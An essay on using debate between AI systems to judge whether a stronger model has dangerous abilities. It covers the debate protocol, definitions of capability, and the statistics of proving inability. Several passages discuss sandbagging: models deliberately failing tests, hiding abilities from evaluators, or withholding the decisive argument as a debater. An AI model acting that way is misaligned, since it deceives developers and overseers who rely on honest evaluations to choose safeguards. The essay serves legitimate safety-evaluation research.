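# Debate between AI systems as evidence about a stronger model's dangerous abilities

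## How AI debate works and what it would have to show about a stronger model

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A judge who could not work out the answer alone may still be able to tell which debater is lying if the other points out the lie. Most research treats debate as a way to train AI systems to be honest. It might also help a developer find out whether a new model can do something dangerous when the model is stronger than any person or AI system available to assess it.

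### The decision and the evidence for it

Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks that tie precautions to their models' abilities. Under a typical rule, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025, several developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had crossed such a threshold.

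Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the company's judgment that the model could help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same judgment about the next model, partly because that model had not improved on several weaknesses the company considered disqualifying. This kind of reasoning depends on assessors being able to recognise a weakness when a model displays one.

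The evidence comes largely from dangerous capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines these as tests of whether an AI system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, a level at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm. It would be unethical to ask an amateur to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so assessors use proxy tasks: multiple-choice questions, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, free-form answers that experts grade, and trials in which people try something difficult with the model's assistance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Failure on the proxy tasks supports an inability safety case, which is based on the model lacking the ability to do the harm.

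Someone also has to know the right answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test called Bio-Probe, for which the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. Establishing the right answers took real laboratory work. Testers also have little time. SecureBio, an outside group, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. One of the variants it tested had no biological safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

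A low score may also mean that the assessors did not get the best performance out of the model. Trying to do so, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. The DeepMind researchers cite work that raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included software tools and step-by-step reasoning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. Some further improvement is always possible, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open the question of how much elicitation an evaluation needs.

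Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, use the word slightly more broadly, for any concealment of a model's true capabilities, including when a malicious developer trains it in or a failed attempt to remove an ability leaves it behind. They worry that developers would underestimate such a model and deploy it with too few safeguards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability during a test to avoid restrictions from holding back effort on safety work such as security review. Both could happen in a debate about abilities, since the model under assessment could deliberately fail its tests and a model acting as debater could withhold the argument that would expose it. Anthropic already considers this possibility in its *Risk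 Report* (2026), where the argument about misaligned models starts with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation listed is that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

Suppose the new model knows more about virology or hacking than any expert or older model the developer can consult. The assessors may fail to think of the route by which it could do harm. They may also mistake a working plan for nonsense, or a half-hearted attempt for a full effort. The systems most able to notice these errors would be about as strong as the model itself, and the developer has no independent reason to trust them. Debate is a proposal for using such systems anyway, by having them argue against each other.

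### From question to verdict

In the version Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, perhaps after being told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

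In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments, rather than listing every consideration for and against the two places, and each tries to steer that line to a point where the other's case fails. If both debaters are strong, the end of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice who can count the score at the end of a game of Go learns something about moves that only an expert could evaluate.

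During training, the verdict becomes the reward. Copies of the same model can play both sides through many debates, and if true answers win more often, the model learns to give them. The developer can then skip the debate and ask the model directly. A developer deciding about a dangerous ability might instead hold the debate and treat the verdict as evidence. This use is more demanding, because one wrong verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) limits its argument to settings where a few mistakes can do only a little damage. Releasing a model with a hidden weapons ability does not seem to be such a setting.

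The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their answers, even the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to see whether the correct side wins. The honest debater is then the one assigned the correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Both wrote at the same time in every round because earlier work suggested that judges may favour whoever speaks second. In a debate about a model's abilities, one debater would defend an ability claim, that the assessed model can do a stated task under stated conditions. The other would defend an inability claim, that it cannot do the task under any of those conditions. The assessed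 model might itself be one of the debaters.

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge faces the same question and two answers but talks to only one adviser, the consultant, whom the experimenters assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge can question the consultant for as many rounds as seem worthwhile. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument either way. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training AI assistants on human ratings, in which a single system learns to produce whatever the rater finds convincing. A developer who asks one strong model to report on another, with nobody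 to contradict it, is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments have to test whether this holds in any particular setting. Their theoretical case for it comes from mathematics.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues analyze debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one powerful AI system can give H a piece of evidence to check, H can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are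 hard to find.

Adding an opponent extends the range of problems the judge can decide. Alice offers a statement x, Bob replies with y, and Alice can guarantee a win if some x persuades the judge whatever Bob replies. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". The theorem states that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

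Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure, since the first is right. Alice divides again, into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12, where 11 is the only prime. She then claims that there is a prime among 9 and 10, and finally that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses. A false total always has a false part, so Bob can always lead her to a false claim about a single number. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same game would take a hundred halvings, and the judge would still only have to add pairs of numbers and test one number.

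Later work strengthened the result. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's 2019 debate research, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added a rule that lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent and quote any inconsistency. In theory, this extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for any problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits of the transcript, where n is the length of the input. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

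These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never errs. Bob could expose Alice only because he knew the true count in every range, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for n-bit numbers. A weaker Bob might know that the total was wrong but not which half to attack. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", and Buhl and colleagues say it remains unclear whether debate will work between debaters with limited computing power. The prime game also ends in a fact that the judge can check, which not every dispute does. The 2018 paper points out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

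### Five premises

Buhl and colleagues name three key assumptions behind their safety case: debaters do not hold back winning strategies, the protocol stops false arguments from winning even when neither debater can feasibly find the flaw, and human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Claims about what a model can do require two more assumptions, one about the claim itself and one about the evidence for it. A verdict on a stronger model's abilities is trustworthy only if all of the following hold.

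1. The claim has a definite meaning. "Can help an amateur build a bioweapon" leaves open which weapons count, how much help is enough and how hard the assessors must try to elicit it, so both debaters may be right about different claims.
2. Whichever side is right can show it. A recorded success may settle that a model can do something, but it is much less obvious what a debater could produce to show that no prompt, tool or further training would ever bring a success about.
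3. A debater knows the truth and is willing to say it. The best-informed debater may be the assessed model itself, which may not know what it could do with better tools and may have reason to hide what it does know.
4. The honest debater can locate the flaw in a false argument. The case for an inability claim may combine hundreds of test results with estimates of what better elicitation would add, and the error could sit anywhere among them.
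5. The judge recognises a flaw once the honest debater points it out. With a model that outstrips every available expert, the flaw may lie in a technical step that no judge understands, and human judges are in any case inclined to accept arguments for what they already believe.

Researchers have usually secured the first three of these by their choice of questions. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and their debaters could read the story and show the judge verified quotations from it. Barnes and colleagues looked for physics puzzles with one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood the problem. They ran into trouble with a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happened but neither debaters nor experimenters could find a compelling explanation for it.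 They did not expect debate to work where a debater can say only that the evidence points one way, without knowing the reason. Much of the evidence about an AI model's abilities has the same problem, because a run succeeds or fails and often nobody can explain why. No published experiment appears to have tested debate directly on a claim about a dangerous ability, so the evidence on each premise has to come from theory and from experiments on other kinds of question.

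## What it means to say that a model can do something

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. One exercise, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. A late version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Suppose two debaters argue over whether GPT-5.5 "can carry out cyberattacks", one citing the three successes and the other the seven failures. Both describe the results accurately, so the judge cannot choose between them until somebody settles what "can" means. The claim does not yet satisfy the first of the five premises, which was that it has a definite meaning.

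### Trying and succeeding

According to the conditional analysis, a traditional view in philosophy, someone can do a thing if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this view to AI models. They start from the definition they think most AI researchers have in mind, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the tools and the method for picking each next word. This already explains why a failed test does not show that an ability is missing. An expert on Ming vases may miss a forgery in a badly lit room, and a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another.

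Reliable success can be a coincidence, though. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding. The same happens in real tests when a model has seen the answers during training. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found it had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

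They therefore add the conditional, defining a model as able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across test questions, it succeeds if it tries. "Trying" here requires no will or intention. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. They propose testing this by checking that the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If the user replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will give a different answer, but the model that has been told to say 57 will not, so it fails the first part of the test. If the user writes "plus" instead of the plus sign, a model that is adding will give the same answer as before.

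Harding and Sharadin propose assessing a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding every output that is not an attempt, and measuring how often the remaining ones succeed. Refusals are therefore not evidence about ability, while failed attempts count against it. They argue that training on human ratings, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how often its attempts succeed.

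*Abilities* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a well-known philosophical objection to the conditional analysis with an example from Keith Lehrer. Someone is so averse to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that they could never choose to take one. The conditional is true, because they would take one if they chose to, but it seems wrong to say that they can take one. The AI equivalent would be a model that refuses so consistently that no prompt ever gets it to try. Harding and Sharadin concede that people would probably say such a model had lost the ability, and that this is a problem for their definition.

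Harding and Sharadin, drawing on work by Mandelkern and colleagues, propose that a model can do a task if some action is practically available to it and it would do the task if it tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, which Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain further. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce text that amounts to the action. That gives the term a meaning, but the probability depends on the prompt and on any later training, so somebody still has to decide which prompts and how much training to allow.

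Another old counterexample is the good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, yet she can make putts like that. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by requiring reliable success, so an ability claim needs a success rate. They also think the rate should depend on the ability, since a single success may be cause for concern for some harmful outputs.

The behavioural test for trying can mistake deliberate errors for honest failures, which matters more when assessing dangerous abilities. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then subtracts one. Asked for 23 + 34 it answers 56, asked for 24 + 34 it answers 57, and rephrasing makes no difference. It passes both parts of the test, so its answers count as honest failures and the assessors conclude that it cannot add. A sandbagging model could do much the same on a harder task, where nobody would notice the pattern. Harding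 and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot always show what an output was aimed at, and that researchers may have to look at the computation inside the model.

### Four readings of "can"

Even people who agree about trying may disagree about how far assessors should go to get a successful attempt. At least four readings of "can" are in use:

- The model does the task when asked.
- The model does the task with the best prompt and tools. This is closest to Harding and Sharadin's definition, which allows any background conditions but keeps the model's parameters fixed.
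- The model does the task after modest fine-tuning, meaning a small amount of further training. Harding and Sharadin regard the result as a different model, strictly speaking. If the training took very little computing power compared with the original training, they accept its success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.
- The model could be trained to do the task. With no limit on data or computing power, this is probably true of most large models and most tasks that any model can do, so it says little about the model in question.

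The last two differ only in the amount of training, so a claim needs a stated limit on training to distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power needed to bring it out.

The readings can diverge widely for a perfectly refusing model. Suppose that a model learned to break into networks before its developer trained it to refuse, and that it now refuses whatever the prompt. No such model is known to exist. Harding and Sharadin note that fine-tuning easily undoes the refusal training of real models, even when nobody intends it to, so suppose that it would easily undo this model's refusals too.

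| Reading | Can this model attack a network? | Where the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does it when asked | No | Ordinary use |
| Does it with the best prompt and tools | No | Deliberate misuse through the developer's own service |
| Does it after modest fine-tuning | Yes | Theft or publication of the model's parameters |
| Could be trained to do it | Yes | Almost nowhere, since it is true of so many models |

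A developer could reasonably act on the two "no" answers if it keeps the parameters secure and does not let customers fine-tune the model, but not if it plans to publish the parameters. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect output filter lacks the ability in that deployment but keeps it in general, much as a glass packed in foam is still fragile.

### What published results leave out

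Researchers often report too little for a reader to tell which interpretation their results support. *Frontier Lag* searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. An AI model screened the 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that gave a numerical result for a named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It also extracted details from the full text of 4,766 of these papers. Two people checked the AI model's work by coding a sample by hand.

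Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.18%, disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. Most (71.9%) described their prompting strategy. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 18.4% of papers gave the date of the test, which a reader may need to know which version a name like "ChatGPT" refers to. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year.

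The auditors also compared each paper's best model with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is less reliable than the others because most papers gave no test date, so the auditors assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

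*Frontier Lag* illustrates how much can be lost by taking a score of 80.8% on a software engineering benchmark and removing reasoning, tools and other aids until the score falls to 9.9%. Most of the steps are estimates, and several also swap in a weaker model, so the drop does not measure the effect of the settings alone. A result can also be correct even if some settings go unreported. The audit covers applied research rather than tests for dangerous abilities, where reporting may be better or worse. Still, debaters would presumably quote published research, and one defending an inability claim could cite a paper that found that "AI" fails at a task. The judge could not tell whether the model in that paper had a fair chance to succeed unless the other debater knew more than the paper disclosed.

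### Switching meanings in the middle of a debate

A dishonest debater can exploit a vague "can" by using one meaning to defend the claim and another to draw a conclusion from it. Barnes and colleagues kept running into this tactic in their experiments with human debaters. In one of their examples, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and splits them into three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first group, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Each answer sounds fine alone, but together they count 5 twice.

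A debater can also exploit the ambiguity of "cannot" when a model refuses every request. Suppose the debater argues that the model cannot attack a network, so the developer does not need to guard its parameters against theft. If the opponent disputes the inability, the debater replies that the model has refused every request. If the opponent disputes the conclusion, the debater replies that thieves have no use for a model that cannot attack networks. The first reply takes "cannot" to mean that the model does not do it when asked, and the second takes it to mean that the model could not do it even after fine-tuning. The opponent could cheat too, by showing that the model could be trained to attack networks and then warning that ordinary users might soon use it for attacks, even though it refuses their requests.

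The judge cannot simply penalize vagueness, because an honest debater with a few hundred characters per turn will also be vague. Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent. The honest debater asks a copy from before the dispute whether "cannot" covers a fine-tuned model. The copy must answer without knowing which part of the argument the honest debater will attack. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the inability claim. If it says no, the honest debater attacks the inference about theft. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

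Barnes and colleagues thought this helped in the examples they worked through, but were not sure it would always work. Their argument for it assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest one can predict how the copies will answer. A sufficiently evasive debater might avoid committing to anything. The researchers also suspected that the game has no stable solution, since each debater benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent's copies while staying consistent with its own, and this could make training erratic.

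### A claim that two debaters could argue about

It is simpler to settle the obvious ambiguities before the debate starts and leave cross-examination for the ones nobody foresaw. Developers already do something like this when, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes, they tie a capability threshold to a particular score on a set of tasks. "The model can carry out cyberattacks" might become the following, where the numbers are only for illustration:

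> The version of the model saved on 1 December, working alone, completes an unseen 30-step attack on a closed test network in at least 10% of attempts. It has a command line, standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens of text per attempt. Assessors may use any prompt. They may also fine-tune the model on anything except this exercise and its solution, using up to 0.1% of the computing power used to train it.

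The inability claim is then that no permitted combination of prompt and fine-tuning reaches 10%. The ability and inability claims require very different evidence, but they can no longer both be true.

The claim specifies a saved version because a model can change between tests without getting a new name. The late version of Mythos Preview, newer than the one in AISI's earlier reports, also solved a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that exercise before. The claim also specifies a token limit because a model may succeed when given more tokens. Until recently, more tokens rarely changed the result because the model would lose track of what it was doing. Since November 2025, AISI and the security company Irregular have found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An inability claim that holds at one budget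 could therefore be false at ten times that budget, and a criminal group or a state may be willing to spend more than the assessors did.

The exercise has to be unseen so that the model cannot repeat a memorised solution. The rules should also define what counts as completing it, or a debater could claim success for a run that reached the end through a fault in the test software. The bar for "can" is as low as 10% because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The bar might be higher for attacks in which one failure alerts the victim. If the bar were 50%, Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones would suggest that it can complete the exercise, and GPT-5.5's 3 in 10 would suggest that it cannot, though ten attempts are too few to be sure of either.

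The words "working alone" exclude how much a model helps a person, which matters in many safety frameworks. Harding and Sharadin treat that as a separate question, since a novice might manage to write malware with help from a model that could not write it unaided. The claim also concerns a test network, which may lack the security staff and odd configurations of a real one. A debate could therefore settle the claim correctly and still leave the developer unsure whether the model could attack a hospital. Defining the claim more precisely makes it easier to debate, but the developer's decision then depends more on judging that success or failure in the exercise is a good guide to what would happen outside it.

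## Why showing that a model can is easier than showing that it cannot

Suppose two debaters accept the wording of the claim about the 30-step attack on a closed network, with its 10% bar. The claim that the model has this ability is true if a single permitted way of using the model works, while the claim that it lacks the ability is true only if every permitted way fails, including prompts nobody has written and fine-tuning nobody has tried. This is a problem for the second premise, that whichever side is right can show that it is right.

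### One success against every possible failure

Let M be the set of permitted ways of using the model, where each member m is a combination of prompt, tools and fine-tuning. Let r(m) be the model's success rate when assessors use it that way. The claims are then:

- Ability: ∃m ∈ M such that r(m) ≥ 10%.
- Inability: ∀m ∈ M, r(m) < 10%.

A debater who claims that a model has a dangerous ability can settle the question with a concrete demonstration, consisting of a prompt, a set of tools and recordings of enough successful runs. The judge can have someone repeat the runs and does not need to understand why the prompt works. A debater who claims that the model lacks the ability has no similar demonstration to offer, because a recording of a failed run shows only that one attempt failed.

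One success would prove that the model can complete the attack, but showing that it succeeds at or above a given rate takes a few more. Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones support a success rate of at least 30%, with 95% confidence. GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 support a rate of at least 8.7%, just short of a 10% threshold. A few dozen more attempts would probably show whether it meets that threshold.

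Debate would make inability as easy to show as ability if the opponent were perfect. Such an opponent would name any way of using the model that worked, so the judge could treat its silence as proof that none exists. A real opponent may be silent because it did not find the right prompt, could not run enough tests or withheld the answer. An honest debater can therefore win with a true ability claim by its own work, but to win with a true inability claim it has to convince the judge that somebody searched hard for a counterexample and would have reported it.

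Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of a model's behaviour can only establish lower bounds on its abilities. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability, but they think a failure is not strong evidence that the ability is missing, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the model's best performance. Developers therefore need safeguards that cover more than the model has demonstrated, but they do not know how much more.

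### What a run of failures rules out

Part of the difficulty comes from chance, and more attempts reduce that part. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after n straight failures, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

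| Failures in a row | Highest success rate left open | Attempts that give about an even chance of a success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 7 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 23 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 69 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 694 |

If every attempt fails, 29 attempts are enough to rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence, at least for one way of using the model. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 2.9 billion tokens. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000 failures. That rate may still matter if an attacker can automate the attempts, since 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

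A model can score zero on a test even if its success rate is above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how further training affects reasoning, notes that if a language model fails a problem 128 times, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%. That may be close enough to zero for research on training, but a model that succeeds at that rate would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

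A better approach is to choose a tolerable rate in advance and then calculate how many consecutive failures would support a claim that the system's true rate is below it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) analyzes this rule. For a tolerable rate of 1%, the rule requires 299 consecutive failures. However, a system with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row, so the rule would usually not confirm that its rate is below 1%.

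In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) point out that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot. They treat an inability claim as a hypothesis test, which determines whether k successes in n independent trials are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold p₀. The test allows for occasional successes but then requires more trials. With a 10% threshold, a single success raises the number of trials needed from 29 to 46.

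They also propose a sequential test, which checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once there is enough. When the ability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. They add corrections for developers who test many abilities at once, because more tests mean a greater chance of at least one mistake. If a developer tests 20 abilities and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one could be as high as 64%, assuming the errors are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 20 abilities, which raises the number of failures needed to exclude a 1% success rate from 299 to 597.

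Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative findings at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A debater could expose this kind of error fairly easily, since the judge needs only the number of trials and a formula to check the claim.

More trials do not help if the assessors are using the wrong prompt, because the formula bounds r(m) for only one m, not for other ways of using the model. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many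 patients a trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, which for an AI model corresponds to the quality of the elicitation.

### Ways of using the model that nobody tried

Better elicitation can change a result far more than sampling error does. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model different tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. More runs of the original test would have reduced the sampling error, but would not have shown that the model could exploit the other flaws.

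In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, for example, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives an AI agent a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, up to running any code the attacker chooses. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends when the agent replies without using a tool, for instance to say that further progress is infeasible. The agents could take up to 2,000 turns, but 93% of runs by the model MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 97% by DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended this way before reaching that limit.

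On the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had fully solved in earlier tests, MiMo scored 32.4% under the original rule. Its score rose to 53.3% when the researchers told it to continue after each stop and had it summarise its work when its context filled up. They then also restarted the agent from a summary whenever it began to stop repeatedly, and told it to write "I have not yet found a way" in its summaries instead of "impossible". With all these changes and no retraining, MiMo scored 67.0%, above the 58.6% that GPT-5.5 had achieved in a shorter test.

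An assessor could easily have stopped too soon. When the researchers only told DeepSeek to continue, its average gain fell from 1.57 signs of progress in turns 101 to 200 to 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. The changes to the summaries still raised its average score further, so this slowdown did not mean the model had reached its limit. The agents' own judgments were also unreliable. After declaring a step impossible, DeepSeek achieved it in the same run 10.6% of the time, and MiMo 13.7% of the time. They achieved a step about twice as often when they had not called it impossible, perhaps because they tended to say this about harder steps or because saying it discouraged them from trying.

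Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that ruling out every mistake a model might make would take an enormous search. Testers can estimate a model's average performance on a fixed range of tasks from a random sample, whatever its internal workings. But in general they cannot confirm that it gets every task right, because all its mistakes may be on a few tasks that nobody sampled. If inputs are n bits long and the model gets M of them wrong, testers need on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries to distinguish it from a perfect model. For 40-bit inputs and 1,000 mistakes, that is about a billion queries.

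Wu and colleagues discuss claims that a model always succeeds, but their reasoning also applies to claims that it always fails. A model might fail with almost every prompt and succeed with a few that nobody thought of. *Missing data as data* observes that reports of no burglaries from 99% of a city's people are better evidence that there were none than the same reports from only 10%. Assessors can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, but they start with the ones most likely to work, so failures on those prompts are stronger evidence of inability than the worst-case theorem suggests.

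### A model that perceives more than its evaluator

The burglary example assumes that people report truthfully, but a model may not. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asks what an evaluator can learn from the behaviour of a model that might be hiding an ability. The theory describes every agent, human or AI, by which inputs it can tell apart. An agent must respond the same way to two inputs it cannot tell apart. One agent is sharper than another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs the other can, plus some the other cannot.

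In Mahran's example, there are 20 inputs, each a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it. It reads only the final answer, so a valid and a flawed solution ending in 7 look identical. Consider how different models might respond:

- A model that understands both the reasoning and the answer always replies with a valid solution that has the matching answer. It passes.
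- A model that reads only the answer gives exactly the same replies. It also passes, and the evaluator cannot tell that the other model understands more.
- A model that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and to one ending in 8. The evaluator rejects at least one of them.

A model that detects finer distinctions than the evaluator can work out which ones the evaluator detects and ignore the rest. A model that detects fewer cannot make up the missing ones, so the evaluator can expose it by testing a pair that only the evaluator can tell apart. Passing therefore shows that the model detects at least as much as the evaluator, but not how much more, which Mahran calls a floor without a ceiling. Pressing the model harder does not raise the floor unless the evaluator can also detect more.

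An evaluator who treated failure as a sign of hiding would accuse the honest model that misreads 8s and clear the one that is hiding its understanding of the reasoning. If a second evaluator who can judge the reasoning joins in, a cooperative model can then demonstrate that it understands the reasoning. But a model that wants to hide its understanding can keep giving the same replies as before, and it will fail on flawed solutions exactly as a model without the ability does.

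Mahran proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that copies its behaviour exactly. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. By this reasoning, Anthropic would need evidence beyond its models' behaviour in tests to support its claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

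The theorems make the strong assumptions that an agent always gives the same reply to the same input, apart from any randomness that the theory counts as part of the input, and carries no memory from one test to the next. A coarser model is guaranteed to fail only if the evaluator tries every input, which Mahran acknowledges is infeasible. A model that hides an ability must know how its target behaves, be able to compute the right replies and choose to give them. Telling inputs apart is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient, since a program that copies its input passes Mahran's test without understanding anything.

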